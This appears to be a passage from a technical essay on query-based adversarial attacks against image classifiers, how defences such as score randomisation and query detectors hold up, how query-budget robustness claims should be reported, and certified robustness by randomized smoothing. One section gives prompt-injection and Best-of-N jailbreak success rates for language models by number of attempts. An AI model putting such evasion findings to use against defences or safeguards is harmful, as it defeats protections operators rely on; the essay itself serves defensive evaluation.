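The Square Attack's remaining successes took only 14 queries on average. Most presumably came on pictures where the opening stripes or the first few squares already fool the model, so the attacker hardly needs scores. Doubling the bound to 0.1 makes such pictures more common and raises the attack's success rate to 86.9%.

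Adapting to the defence helps the attacker considerably. On a CIFAR-10 network, attackers who spent 100 queries where the plain attack spends one succeeded on 72% to 74% of pictures. Their successful attacks averaged 2,000 to 2,200 queries, about 18 times the average of 115 on the undefended network. Even 2,200 queries would have fitted into Clarifai's free allowance.

The paper also reports success at four budgets, which few others do. In that test the plain Square Attack succeeded on 44.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries and on 46.2% within 10,000. *Random Logit Scaling* takes this flat curve as a sign that the defence is robust and doesn't merely delay the attack. But the same table has a similarly flat curve for AAA, an older defence that distorts scores in a fixed pattern, with 44.0% at 1,000 queries and 46.2% at 10,000. Elsewhere in the paper, an attack adapted to AAA raises success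 from 45.8% to 81.4%, so a flat curve shows only that more queries don't help the attack being tested.

The defence also does little against attackers who ignore the scores, as the paper acknowledges. The paper adds that label-only attacks need far more queries, but this is out of date for untargeted attacks, since DPAttack needs an average of 180 on an ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker facing disturbed scores would therefore do better to use a label-only attack.

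Researchers continue to propose defences of this type. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) is aimed specifically at score-based attackers who adapt.

### Whether a higher cost is enough

The designers of these defences mostly don't claim to prevent attacks. Lee and colleagues say their results don't rule out adversarial examples, but that an attacker would need many more queries to find them. *Random Logit Scaling* says that an attacker can remove the effect of the randomness with enough repeated observations, but that doing so takes more queries and makes the attack easier to detect.

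Modest measures are reasonable because a spammer who earns a few cents per message will not pay $1,500 to get one picture past a filter. Disturbing the scores and detecting suspicious queries might also work better together, because an attacker who repeats queries to get around disturbed scores gives a detector more to find. The papers tested the two defences separately, so how much combining them would help is unknown.

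The 2019 detector raised the cost of an undetected attack from $20 to $1,500 and the number of queries by a factor of 72, or about 6 bits. This increase may not last. Query counts for ordinary networks have fallen by 3 to 9 bits, so a comparable improvement in attacks could cancel the whole gain. The value of an adversarial image also depends on how often it can be used. If an attacker can post the same picture a thousand times, the cost per use is a thousandth of the cost of making it.

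Raising the cost of an attack therefore helps an operator most when they know roughly what a successful attack is worth and regularly check what it costs. It helps much less when a single success does serious damage.

### Language models and numbers of attempts

Developers of language models also report attack success by number of attempts. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, using a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to take over the model's behaviour by hiding instructions in material it reads. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

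If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 38% of the time and within a hundred 99% of the time. The measured rate after a hundred attempts is much lower, so some cases must be far harder than others, as some images are for the Square Attack. The single-attempt rate is therefore not enough to calculate the risk at a hundred attempts, and a developer who published only that rate would leave out most of the risk from a persistent attacker.

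In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests. They succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like a query count, each percentage applies only to one attack, one model and one date. The percentages for prompt injection also can't be compared with those for harmful requests, because they measure different things.

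### What a budget claim should contain

A robustness claim stated as a query budget should include the attacks tested, the test date, what the attacker knows, and how large a change to the input is allowed. It should also include attack success rates at several budgets, a margin for better attacks, and a date for retesting. The cases above show what goes wrong when one of these is missing.

Accuracy at a single query budget doesn't show whether a network resists an attack or only delays it. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, a ResNet-18 trained with default settings kept 26% accuracy under a Square Attack limited to 500 queries. When Krone and colleagues allowed the same attack 10,000 queries against another ResNet-18, with the same perturbation bound, fewer than 1% of the images withstood it. The two groups trained their networks separately, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that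 much of the accuracy left at 500 queries would disappear with a larger budget.

The attacker's knowledge matters because a defence against one attacker can help another. The same paper compares networks trained at different learning rates, which control the size of each training step:

| Learning rate | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Under the Square Attack, 500 queries | Under a transfer attack with ten surrogates |
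|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 13% | 48% |

The first network would seem more robust if judged only by queries, even though an attacker with surrogates fools it every time. The paper's explanation is that a smoother network is harder to attack with queries but easier to attack with examples made on other smooth networks.

The attacks should include some adapted to the defence, because Blacklight and AAA both looked strong against standard attacks and weak against adapted ones. The claim should also state the number of test pictures, because an attack success rate of zero is much stronger evidence with 1,000 pictures than with 20.

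The hardest part of setting a query budget is choosing a margin for future attacks that need fewer queries. In the past, the number of queries needed fell by 3 bits (a factor of 8) for untargeted attacks and 9 bits (a factor of about 500) for targeted ones. With margins of that size, an operator whose network withstands today's attacks for 10,000 queries could promise 1,250 queries against untargeted attacks, but only about 20 against targeted ones, which is hardly worth promising. No margin helps with pictures for which random stripes fool the network on the first query.

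For adversarially trained networks, a white-box test is probably a better guide than past declines in query counts, because it also finds adversarial examples that black-box attacks still miss. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Djilani and colleagues tested, an operator would plan for AutoAttack's 43.8% success rate instead of the Square Attack's 16.1%. A stronger white-box attack could still raise that figure.

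A margin in bits makes little sense for a detector, which can go from stopping nearly every attack to stopping almost none, so the review date matters more. The fall in query counts from NES to the Square Attack took about two years, and Blacklight lasted about three years before adapted attacks defeated it. A yearly review seems reasonable, with an extra one whenever someone publishes an attack on the same type of defence.

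Written this way, the claim for Random Logit Scaling would read roughly as follows. In July 2026, the standard Square Attack, given 10,000 queries, fooled a protected ResNet-50 on 49% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a bound of 0.05 and on 87% with a bound of 0.1. Adapted attackers reached 72% to 74% on a CIFAR-10 network, and the defence offers little protection against attackers who use only labels. The next test is due by July 2027. An operator could plan with this claim, although it is less impressive than the paper's headline claim that robustness to the Square Attack improves "by up to 80%".

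### Certified robustness

Some robustness claims hold regardless of the number of queries. A classifier is certifiably robust at an image if there is a proof that no change to the image within a stated bound changes its classification. An attacker then can't find an adversarial example within that bound, even with a billion queries or access to the network's parameters.

For large networks, the best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The service adds random Gaussian noise of size σ to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, gets that label. Then the answer cannot change as long as the Euclidean size of the attacker's change is less than

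R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The proof uses the fact that a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the classifier must label them in similar proportions. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. A change of size r then lowers the share of copies given the original label from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

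The service has to estimate p by sampling, which limits how large R can be. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ. More noise increases the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of the test pictures at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The Euclidean attack tests described earlier mostly allowed changes of 5 or more, at least ten times as large. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, a change of 0.5 alters each value by about a third of a brightness step, whereas a maximum-norm bound of 0.05 allows about 13 steps.

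Within its radius, though, the certificate doesn't depend on which attacks exist, so it needs no list of attacks, margin or review date. For larger changes, and for the 51% of pictures without a certificate at this radius, an operator still has to rely on the results of attacks tried so far.
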